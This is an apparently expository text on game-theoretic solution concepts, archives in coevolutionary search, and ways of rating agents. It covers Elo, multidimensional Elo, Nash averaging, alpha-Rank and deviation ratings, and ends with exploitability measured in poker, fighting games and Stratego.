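The Pareto-optimal set contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and strictly better on at least one. For example, if candidate A is the best on test 1, C is the best on test 3, and B beats A on test 3 and C on test 1, then all three belong to the set. Keeping them all preserves useful skills but doesn't determine which one to use. According to the slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*, a solution concept of this type also keeps all three moves in rock-paper-scissors.

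Nash equilibrium allows players to mix their choices at random. We can treat the table as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a candidate to get a high score and the other chooses a test to keep the score low. If the first player chooses A with probability x and C otherwise, the expected score is 10x on test 1 and 9(1 − x) on test 3. Both equal 90/19, or about 4.74, when x = 9/19. The same mixture averages about 7.89 on test 2, so it guarantees an expected score of at least 90/19 whatever the tester does.

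No other mixture guarantees more, because the tester can choose test 1 with probability 9/19 and test 3 with probability 10/19. A and C then average 90/19 each, and B averages only 4. The equilibrium therefore gives B zero probability, even though B is the safest single candidate. The mixture averages more than B on every test, although neither A nor C alone dominates B.

These disagreements disappear when some candidate passes every test. If the tests are pass or fail and each has a positive weight, all five solution concepts accept only candidates that pass every test, or mixtures of those candidates. Sorting is such a problem, since a correct network sorts every input. The choice of solution concept therefore mattered less for Hillis than it does in a game where different opponents require different skills.

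### Progress that the search cannot undo

Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, considers an algorithm that stores everything it has found and periodically reports its best solution so far. Ficici shows that some solution concepts guarantee the reports never get worse, but the one behind the conventional algorithm doesn't.

The table shows how this can happen with maximum expected utility. Suppose the algorithm starts with all three candidates but discovers the tests one at a time, weighting the discovered tests equally. After finding test 3, it reports C. After adding test 1, it switches to A, whose total is 10 against C's 9. A still leads after test 2 is added. On a fourth test, A scores 0, B scores 4 and C scores 10. This brings the totals to 20 for A, 16 for B and 25 for C, so the algorithm switches back to C. Ficici compares solutions using a relation under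 which two solutions can't each be better than the other, so the switch to A and the switch back to C can't both be improvements.

A Nash equilibrium can't come back in this way if the algorithm keeps every strategy it finds. The algorithm drops an equilibrium only when it finds a strategy that lets one player do better by switching, and the player could still do better as long as that strategy is available. A solution concept with this guarantee is called monotonic.

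Real algorithms can't store everything, so researchers designed archives that keep only what a particular solution concept needs. Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, introduced Nash Memory, which stores a mixture of strategies and a reserve. When the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the algorithm computes a new equilibrium from that strategy and everything it has stored. Strategies that the new equilibrium doesn't use go into the reserve in case they become useful again. Ficici and Pollack compare the result to a ratchet, because the mixture gets steadily closer to the quality of a true equilibrium. PSRO similarly keeps old policies and computes equilibria among them. The original Nash Memory handles only symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) extended it to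 asymmetric games in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*.

The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) searches for the Pareto-optimal set. It keeps one archive of candidates and another of pass-or-fail tests. A new candidate enters if no archived candidate dominates it or matches it on every archived test. A new test enters if a new candidate would look useless without it. The algorithm removes dominated candidates but keeps every archived test.

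De Jong shows how discarding tests can erase an ability. Suppose the archive's only candidate passes test X but not test Y, and the algorithm discards X. A new candidate that passes Y but not X now looks strictly better, so it replaces the old one, and the archive no longer has a candidate that passes X. IPCA avoids this because it removes a candidate only when another does at least as well on every archived test. Once a candidate in the archive passes a given group of archived tests, the archive will always contain one that does, and each update to the archive of candidates adds a new group of tests that a single candidate can pass.

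De Jong tried IPCA on a three-number version of the game in which only the position of a test's highest number counts, with mutations that lowered numbers more often than they raised them. IPCA made steady progress over 10,000 generations, averaged across 50 runs, while the same search without its archive quickly got worse.

Another of de Jong's algorithms, MaxSolve, guarantees monotonic progress for maximum expected utility. This can be compatible with Ficici's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two can be about different quantities. When scores are never negative, adding tests can't reduce the best total, but it can change which candidate achieves it. In the example above, the best total rose from 9 to 10 to 20 to 25 as the four tests arrived, while the best candidate changed from C to A and back to C.

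Maintaining archives takes a lot of memory and computation. In de Jong's experiments, IPCA's archive of candidates stayed small, but its archive of tests kept growing, and the algorithm has to evaluate each new candidate against those tests. Nash Memory's guarantee also requires an unlimited reserve, because the algorithm may later need a strategy it has deleted. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, identified unlimited growth as a possible obstacle in complex games and tested a version with limited resources. A layered version of IPCA with small archives made sustained progress, though without a guarantee.

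A perfect archive keeps the search from losing progress, but it can't ensure further improvement, which depends on the process that generates candidates and tests. IPCA eventually reaches the full Pareto-optimal set if there are finitely many candidates and tests and the generator has some chance of producing each one, but this could take impractically long. Many simpler systems don't guarantee against losing progress. They keep the fittest individuals of past generations and use a sample of them as opponents, much as self-play systems use pools of earlier versions of the agent. De Jong objects that such a system selects opponents for playing well, when a weaker opponent might reveal more about the candidates.

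### Keeping an equilibrium without an archive

In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) study whether an algorithm with no archive keeps an equilibrium once it has found one. The equilibrium must be strict, meaning that if only one player switches away from it, that player always does worse. The algorithm has two competing populations of equal size. It builds each new generation by repeatedly selecting a pair of parents, one from each population, and mutating copies of them.

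A coevolutionary algorithm is γ-stable if, once a fraction γ of all possible pairs with one member from each population is at the equilibrium, the fraction almost certainly stays above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Benford and Lehre prove a limit on this stability for games that have a single solution and whose strategies are long strings of zeros and ones. No selection rule makes the algorithm γ-stable on these games if the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged is less than γ.

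They get sharper limits for particular rules. One rule draws two pairs at random and keeps the first, unless one of its members would do worse than its counterpart from the second pair against the same opponent. With this rule and a single strict equilibrium, the algorithm is γ-stable whenever

q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)²

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of 64/81, about 0.79, at γ = 9/16. If mutation flips each bit independently, this allows an average of about 0.12 flips per string. A common default is one flip per string, which makes q about 0.14. Benford and Lehre prove that when a rule chooses between two candidates from each population and q is below 0.25, large populations of long strings soon lose the equilibrium almost completely.

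Their experiments covered three zero-sum games with known equilibria, with 25 runs per setting and populations of 10,000. In every game, the boundary between stable and unstable settings fell between the limits they had proved. If the algorithm reliably finds a zero-sum game's only equilibrium in a reasonable time and is stable there, its long-run average regret becomes exponentially small as the population grows.

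However, very low mutation rates can make an equilibrium harder to find. For the rule above, the formula gives no guarantee when γ is 1/4 or less, so it doesn't ensure that a newly discovered equilibrium will spread from a single copy. The theorem also doesn't apply to equilibria that require randomizing, such as the one in rock-paper-scissors or the mixture of A and C, because a player does equally well with any of the strategies in the mixture.

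### The search and the individual

A solution concept defines the goal of a search, which may have little to do with what any evolved individual pursues. For example, selection rewarded Hillis's parasites for exposing flaws in sorting networks, but each parasite was a list of numbers and didn't pursue anything.

A mixture can also guarantee an average score that none of its members guarantees alone. The combination of A and C guarantees an average of 4.74, but A always scores 0 on test 3, and C always scores 0 on test 1. "Guarantee at least 4.74" therefore describes the population, together with a rule for drawing A or C at random before each match, rather than either candidate. A single agent could provide the same guarantee by randomly choosing which of the two to imitate, but Nash Memory can find the equilibrium without ever producing such an agent.

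## What do Elo ratings and Nash averaging say an agent is good at?

Even with a clear goal for the search, designers need to measure how strong individual agents are. Once agents play far better than people, the only useful opponents are other agents, so designers have to turn a table of their results into scores. Every method of doing this includes an assumption about what makes one agent better than another.

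### Elo ratings and the pool behind them

Arpad Elo designed Elo ratings for chess. On the usual scale, the formula predicts that a player i rated rᵢ beats a player j rated rⱼ with probability

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. After each game, both ratings change:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − p̂ᵢⱼ), rⱼ ← rⱼ − K(S − p̂ᵢⱼ)

S is 1 if i won and 0 if i lost, and K is a step size, typically 16 or 32. With K = 32, an agent rated 100 points above its opponent gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses.

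Elo's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so a rating of 2,000 means nothing until we know who else is in the pool. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) also shows that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings therefore depend only on how many games each player wins, not on which opponents it beats.

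A rising Elo curve during self-play shows only that later versions do better against the opponents used to calculate the ratings. In the disc game, self-play can move an agent all the way around the edge in 36 steps, with each version beating the one before, until it returns to the policy it started with. Suppose each version wins 55% of those games, and the ratings use no others. Each step then adds about 35 points, so the last version is rated about 1,255 points above the first, and the formula predicts that it would beat that identical policy more than 99.9% of the time. If the 36 different versions all play one another, Elo gives them equal ratings.

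### Copying an agent

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, then every agent wins half its games overall. Elo therefore rates all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points in each case.

Adding an identical copy of B changes the ratings, even though no agent has changed. If every pair still plays equally often, A faces two opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to, so its average result rises to (70 + 70 + 30)/3 = 56.7%. Each B stays at 50%, and C falls to 43.3%. Fitting Elo to these results puts A about 35 points above the Bs and C about 35 points below them. The formula now predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually wins 30%. As the number of Bs grows, that prediction approaches 84%.

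Adding copies of an agent can also distort Elo's predictions when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time.

Elo ratings can be a practical problem in self-play, which saves many similar versions of one agent. If a population-based training procedure copies the agents with the highest Elo ratings, a cluster of near-identical agents can skew the ratings enough to determine which agents are copied next.

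### Multidimensional Elo

The log-odds of a win are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 70% chance 0.85 and a 30% chance −0.85. In Elo's model, the log-odds that one agent beats another are proportional to the difference between their ratings, so the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if this sum is zero for every three agents. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70% of the time each, the sum is 2.54, so no set of ratings fits. One remedy is to give each agent more than one number.

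Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, keeps the rating and adds coordinates to represent the cyclic part of the results. The simplest version gives each agent i a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) and, with ratings measured in log-odds, predicts

log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

The last two terms are the payoff of the disc game, so the model gives every agent both a rating and a position on a disc. It fits the 70% cycle exactly when all three agents have the same rating and are spaced 120 degrees apart on the disc, 0.99 from its center. Versions with more pairs of coordinates can fit more complicated cycles.

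Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both models to the results of games between eight Go programs: seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo variants, one that relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that relied on a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant beats policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
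| Policy variant beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favorite in two of the three matches, while mElo predicts the right one in all three. Some improvement is unsurprising because mElo has more parameters to fit. Its rating term is still an average over the pool, so adding a copy of an agent to the pool shifts that term.

### When the wrong model predicts well

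Extra rating parameters also take more games to estimate. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested Elo's model on eight real datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju, and human votes between language models. A statistical test rejected the model on all eight. Players' skills and the way players were matched also changed over time, which the basic model does not account for.

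Yet Elo often predicted the next game better than mElo did, with a lower average error in tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and Renju. In chess and Go, mElo predicted slightly better than Elo but worse than TrueSkill, a system closely related to Elo that also gives each player a single strength.

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total prediction error into the error that would remain with the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight and regret, the extra error made while learning the ratings game by game. Elo's update is a form of gradient descent on a convex loss, so its average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. This bound holds even if the model is false and skills drift. mElo has no such guarantee. When each player has played few games, low regret matters more than having the right model.

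With more data, mElo can predict better than Elo. It did so for Hearthstone, where the data covered 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each, compared with about 52 games per tennis player. But the two methods were nearly level for the language models, which averaged over 23,000 comparisons each. Self-play researchers are usually closer to the Hearthstone case, because they can run as many matches as they like between a small number of saved agents. Elo's success with human players is therefore a weak reason to rely on it for self-play.

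Predicting individual games is also different from ranking players correctly. If every pair is equally likely to meet, Elo eventually ranks players by average win rate. Tang and colleagues show that under other matchmaking schemes it can misorder players even when the true results contain no cycles. Still, Elo often ranks well in practice. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms that choose which agents and tasks to test next, and found that Elo reliably reduced ranking errors. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did about as well on synthetic data and clearly better on results from Atari video games.

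### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, changes how much each opponent counts. It converts the win rates into log-odds and treats the resulting table as a game between two imaginary players, each of whom picks an agent or a random mixture of agents. One player's payoff is the log-odds of their agent beating the other's, and the other player's payoff is the negative of that. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is zero, and an equilibrium mixture is one that no agent in the pool beats on average, measured in log-odds.

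The game may have many equilibria, and Nash averaging picks the one with the most entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is agent i's weight. Entropy is highest when the weights are as even as possible. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exactly one symmetric equilibrium has the maximum entropy. Each agent's rating is its average log-odds of winning against that mixture.

In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third. A's rating is then ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.85 − ⅓ × 0.85 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for B and C. If a second B is added, A and C each keep a weight of one third, and any split of the remaining third between the two Bs is an equilibrium. Maximizing entropy gives each B one sixth. All four agents still have a rating of 0. In general, adding a copy of an agent leaves every rating unchanged, a property called invariance to copies.

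Under Nash averaging, adding an agent that loses to everybody doesn't change the other agents' ratings, since the new agent gets no weight. If the log-odds of winning are exact differences in strength, as in Elo's model, all the weight goes to the strongest agent, or is shared among those tied for first. Every other agent's rating is then its result against the best.

### Ten soccer teams

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used Nash averaging to choose test opponents for agents trained to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. They had no human players or hand-written programs for comparison, so they ran a million matches between ten teams trained by various methods.

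Only three of the ten teams received any weight, and their results were cyclic. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Counting draws overstates how often the favored team won. B had the highest Elo rating at 1,084, followed by C at 1,069, while A was only fifth at 1,016. The gap between B and A implies that B would win about 60% of their matches, though the paper gives this prediction as 62%.

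Liu and colleagues then scored new agents by their goal difference against these three teams, weighted by the equilibrium. The agent with the highest Elo rating in a tournament among all their trained agents did not end up doing best against the three test teams. They took this as a sign that the training population was less varied than the test teams.

### Games with more than two players

Nash averaging relies on properties of two-player zero-sum games. Their equilibria are easy to compute, and each player's payoff is the same in all of them. With more players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, finding an equilibrium can be intractable, and different equilibria can lead to different ratings.

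Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace equilibrium with a model of evolution. For a symmetric two-player game, imagine a population of m individuals who all use the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to a different agent at random. Individuals tend to copy others who earn more, so the newcomer either takes over the whole population or dies out. Its chance of taking over is

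ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

where Δ is the newcomer's payoff advantage over the current agent and α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If Δ is zero, the chance is 1/m. These probabilities define a random walk from one agent to another, and α-Rank orders the agents by the share of time the population spends on each in the long run.

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of +1 and −1, a population of 50 and α = 0.1, a single paper player has an 18% chance of taking over a population of rock players, compared with 2% for a newcomer that is no better or worse than rock. A single scissors player has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The population cycles through the three moves and spends a third of its time on each.

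α-Rank extends to any number of players by giving each role its own population, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of agents. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) uses it to rank combinations of playing styles for trained agents that solve a graph-coloring puzzle together. But adding a copy of an agent can change the ranking. If we add a second B to the 70% cycle and selection is strong, the population spends 40% of its time on A and 20% on each of the others. It leaves C twice as quickly as it leaves A, because either B can displace C but only C can displace A.

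Deviation ratings, which Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deviation Ratings*, combine invariance to copies with any number of players and any payoffs. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a single lottery over everybody's choices at once. No player can gain on average by ignoring the lottery and always making the same choice instead. If σ(a) is the probability that the lottery picks the combination a, and Gₚ is player p's payoff, then the rating of a choice a′ is

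rₚ(a′) = Σ σ(a) [Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a)]

where a₋ₚ stands for the other players' choices. This is what p would gain by switching to a′ every time. At an equilibrium it is never positive, so the best possible rating is zero.

The algorithm looks for a lottery that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the gains that determine this minimum, then repeats the process for the rest until every choice has a rating. Several lotteries may produce the same gains, but the gains are the ratings, so there is no need to choose a single equilibrium. A copied agent only duplicates a condition that the lottery already meets, so no rating changes. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings match Nash averaging apart from a constant.

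Marris and colleagues also tested using ratings to select policies. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Selecting by deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium in both a zero-sum game and a game that wasn't zero-sum, while selecting by plain averages did so only in the zero-sum game.

### Ratings of language models

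On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes determine Elo ratings. Popular kinds of prompts therefore count for more. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what could happen if developers aim for high Elo ratings. Each simulated model had a level of ability in each of several skills, and the simulation repeatedly added whichever new model earned the highest rating.

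In the simulation, models rated by Elo increasingly specialized in the skills that the initial prompts emphasized. The average prompt determines which improvement raises a model's rating fastest, so that improvement is always in the most common skill. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made the specialization worse. With an equilibrium-based rating instead, new models kept shifting their focus between skills, and the range of abilities stayed broad.

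Liu and colleagues also rated 17 real models from around 2024 on 500 prompts, using a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses prompts that separate them. They then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply by the time they had added 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers and may have favored its own, so the ranking is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the test shows how much redundant prompts can affect Elo.

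A game of this kind can have many equilibria, so Liu and colleagues specify how to choose one. Their method starts from mixtures that treat each group of copies as a single option, then gradually makes the players more responsive to payoffs until it reaches an equilibrium. Among the 128 equilibria they compared, the one it chose was the safest for a player unsure what the others would do.

### Objections to Nash averaging

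Nash averaging can depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues extended the method from matches between agents to scores on tasks, by letting one player choose an agent and the other choose a task that is hard for it. Lanctot and colleagues, in their paper on social choice theory, applied this to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Four agents tied for first, and only four games received any weight. After they added a human player and an agent that moved at random, four again tied for first, but the human had replaced one of the original four. Only one game, Breakout, received weight both times.

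Small changes in the results can also cause big jumps in ratings. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. If C beats A 51% of the time, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of 0. If A instead beats C 51% of the time, all the weight moves to A, and B's rating drops to −1.5, even though B's own results haven't changed. Telling 51% apart from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps. Their continuity result guarantees only that a mixture nobody beats on average remains hard to beat after a small change.

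"Re-evaluating Evaluation" responds to the complaint about the pool by recommending that evaluators include as many different agents and tasks as is practical, since redundant and weak entries do no harm. That helps only if someone has thought to build the relevant opponents. The paper acknowledges that Nash averaging is only as good as its data and that it doesn't let users choose the weights.

Ties are easier to defend. When Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to language models on 18 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with different strengths. They argue that if no model is best at everything, ranking the leaders requires an extra assumption about which tasks matter. In a cycle like the soccer teams', a strict ranking would also hide that each leading team usually loses to some opponent.

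Lanctot and colleagues prefer to make the assumption openly. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and let the evaluator choose the voting rule and how much each task counts. The agent Rainbow beat each rival on more games than it lost, both before and after the researchers added the human and the random player. Voting also avoids comparing scores from different games, but it ignores the size of the score differences within each game.

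### What counts as better

Elo favors agents with better average results against the opponents they have played, which is sensible if future opponents will resemble past ones. Nash averaging rewards good results against a mixture of agents that no agent in the pool can beat on average, which suits a designer who expects opponents to be chosen with care. Under α-Rank, a better agent tends to displace others and is hard to displace. Deviation ratings favor choices that a player at a very stable equilibrium could switch to with little loss.

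None of these standards measures what an agent is trying to do, because they all use only results. An agent with a very low rating could be trying to win but playing badly, or it could be good at losing on purpose, like some of the agents Czarnecki and colleagues built for their study of game shapes. Invariance to copies even requires a rating to ignore differences in how agents work, since two agents with identical results count as copies.

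For example, suppose one rock-paper-scissors agent adapts to any opponent and another only counters repeated moves. Every method here would give them the same rating if they did equally well against the pool of opponents. An opponent that exploits the second agent's habit would separate their ratings, but only if it were in the pool.

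## What does exploitability measure, and what does it reveal about an agent's objective?

Exploitability measures an agent's result against the opponent that does best against it, whether or not anyone has built that opponent. Unlike every rating discussed so far, it doesn't depend on which opponents are in the pool.

### Zero exploitability and equilibrium

Let J(π, μ) again be the expected reward of policy π against opponent μ. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value v is the highest average reward that a player can guarantee against every opponent. The exploitability of π is the amount by which its worst result falls short of v:

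expl(π) = v − min_μ J(π, μ)

The opponent that produces this minimum is a best response to π. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, so exploitability is what a best response earns. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's moves, the first player can guarantee an average of about 0.67 if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A first player that averages 0.5 against a best response therefore has an exploitability of about 0.17.

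A pair of policies also has an exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

where J is player 1's reward, the maximum is over player 1's possible policies π₁′ and the minimum is over player 2's possible policies π₂′. Adding and subtracting J(π₁, π₂) inside the bracket splits it into the amount player 1 could gain by switching and the amount player 2 could gain by switching. Neither amount can be negative, so their sum is zero only when neither player can gain, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

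Adding and subtracting v instead shows that the pair's exploitability is the average of the two individual ones. It follows that a single policy has zero exploitability exactly when it belongs to some equilibrium. (Some researchers leave out the ½. Savcı's scores for small games did, which is why always playing the same move scored 2 there and scores 1 here.)

### Being hard to beat and making the most of an opponent

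Against the earlier opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each, the best response is always paper, which earns 0.4 points per round. Its exploitability is 1, the highest possible, because scissors beats it every time. The even mixture earns nothing against the rock-heavy opponent and has an exploitability of 0. There are also compromises:

| Policy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
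|---|---|---|
| Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes its result against this opponent always plays paper, while one that maximizes its worst-case result plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, so no policy achieves both objectives.

The conflict remains even if the agent adapts during a long match. Suppose an agent starts with the even mixture and shifts toward paper when it sees a lot of rock. An opponent who knows this rule can play rock without losing on average while the agent is still playing evenly, then switch to scissors when the agent first shifts toward paper. After that, the opponent can keep playing the best reply to the agent's next mixture, which never loses on average. So any agent that adapts in rock-paper-scissors has positive exploitability, even if it would beat almost everyone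 it is likely to meet.

The even mixture can only break even in rock-paper-scissors because the game has no bad moves to punish. If we add Boone and Piliouras's losing move "Fork", the same mixture wins 10 points a round from anyone who plays Fork. Most complex games have many such bad moves. Rudolph and colleagues note that policies with low exploitability therefore tend to win reliably in practice, although they don't adjust to an opponent's weaknesses.

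### Exact calculation

Once a policy is frozen, its opponent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If a table lists all the payoffs, some single move is always a best response, so a program can find it by trying each move. In a game with many turns, the program can work backward from the final positions and pick the best reply at each step. Hidden information complicates this because the opponent must choose the same reply in every position that looks the same to it, so the program weights those positions by how likely they are, given the frozen policy.

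Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this for five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The largest game has about 29 billion states, but only 27 million situations the players can tell apart. The programs store each policy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of the player's own choices and observations, which takes about a thousandth of the space the full game tree would need. One calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

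Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to test a common belief among researchers that, in games with hidden information, policy-gradient methods need extra machinery from game theory to avoid cycling. These methods adjust a network to make successful actions more likely. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had tuned them badly. They compared three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent and the widely used PPO, with four more specialized methods. The specialized methods were PSRO, R-NaD, one based on fictitious play, and one that used counterfactual regret minimization, which applies a no-regret rule separately at each decision. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then gave the best five ten fresh runs each, for 7,000 runs in all.

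None of the specialized methods outperformed the general-purpose ones, which were about equally hard to exploit. In the four board games, the median PSRO run had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1, close to the worst possible. PSRO is guaranteed to reach zero only with exact best responses and enough rounds, and a budget of 10 million steps was probably too small for either.

The policy-gradient methods produced policies that were hardest to exploit when training added an unusually large bonus for randomness to the reward for winning. The best average results came from bonus weights between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default. Like the pull toward a reference policy, this bonus keeps the agent from committing fully to whatever beats its current opponent.

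Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Four of the games are similar, they tested only one version of each specialized method, and exploitability was still falling in early experiments that ran past 10 million steps. The learned policies were also far from perfect. A check run of magnetic mirror descent on phantom tic-tac-toe ended with an exploitability of about 0.14, while a solver that stores every decision in a table got below 0.001.

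### Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

When a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, researchers freeze the policy and train or program an opponent to beat it. If this exploiter averages 0.6 in a symmetric game, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.6. This is only a lower bound because a better exploiter might exist, and an exploiter that fails to win may just be weak.

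Even a simple exploiter can find weaknesses in a frozen program. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisy and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an exploiter that tracks how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. For each action it considers, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would win if the program didn't fold. It looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again.

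For example, suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and the exploiter's hand would win 32% of the time, so checking is worth 32 chips. If the exploiter bets 100, the program folds 60% of the time. When the program calls, the exploiter wins 20% of the time, gaining 200 chips, and otherwise loses 100. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips, so the exploiter bets.

Strong no-limit programs of that period computed their strategies in a simplified game with few bet sizes, then treated each real bet as the nearest size in that game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that this translation allowed local best response to heavily exploit even the best of them.

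Learned exploiters have had similar success in fighting games. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, Ding (2026) trained Street Fighter II agents with five multi-agent methods. In independent learning, two agents train at the same time and each treats the other as part of the environment. The two-speed version makes one of them learn much more slowly. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all past versions. The other two were PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league. Ding then froze the agent with the highest Elo rating from each method and trained a new PPO agent against it.

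| Training method | Elo (left / right side) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent, two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |

The exploiters beat every agent. Based on Elo ratings, the league's left-side agent would beat the right-side agent from independent learning about 95% of the time, yet exploiters beat both more than 90% of the time. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by blocking and using well-timed low kicks. The exploiters' win rates can't show which method is least exploitable, because each is only a lower bound on exploitability and the differences between them are mostly within the variation between runs.

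### Why winning matches is not enough

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, the first program to surpass the best human players. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the work appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026.

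Ataraxos learned entirely from self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and they trained together for a week on 16 graphics processors, playing 163 million games. Training discouraged both networks from becoming predictable, strongly at first and then gradually less, while shrinking the size of each update. When Sokota and colleagues relaxed this pressure too quickly, the program initially improved fast, but then its play became less varied, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program uses these predictions to simulate 40 moves for each option it considers, starting with the candidate move and continuing with the move network playing both sides.

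Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had a better chance to find weaknesses than most opponents do, because the games were spread over three weeks, he earned extra money for each win or draw, and he knew the program would not adapt. By contrast, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 online games in 2022 against people who didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

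Even so, we can learn little from the match about how exploitable Ataraxos is. Niemeijer averaged (1 − 15)/20 = −0.7 per game, with wins counted as 1 and losses as −1. That implies only that the program's exploitability is at least −0.7, which we already knew because exploitability is never negative.

Sokota and colleagues also played 22 saved versions of the network against one another, with 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, which is evidence against large cycles during training. But the saved versions are not best responses either. The researchers do not report training an exploiter against Ataraxos, so nobody knows how well one would do.

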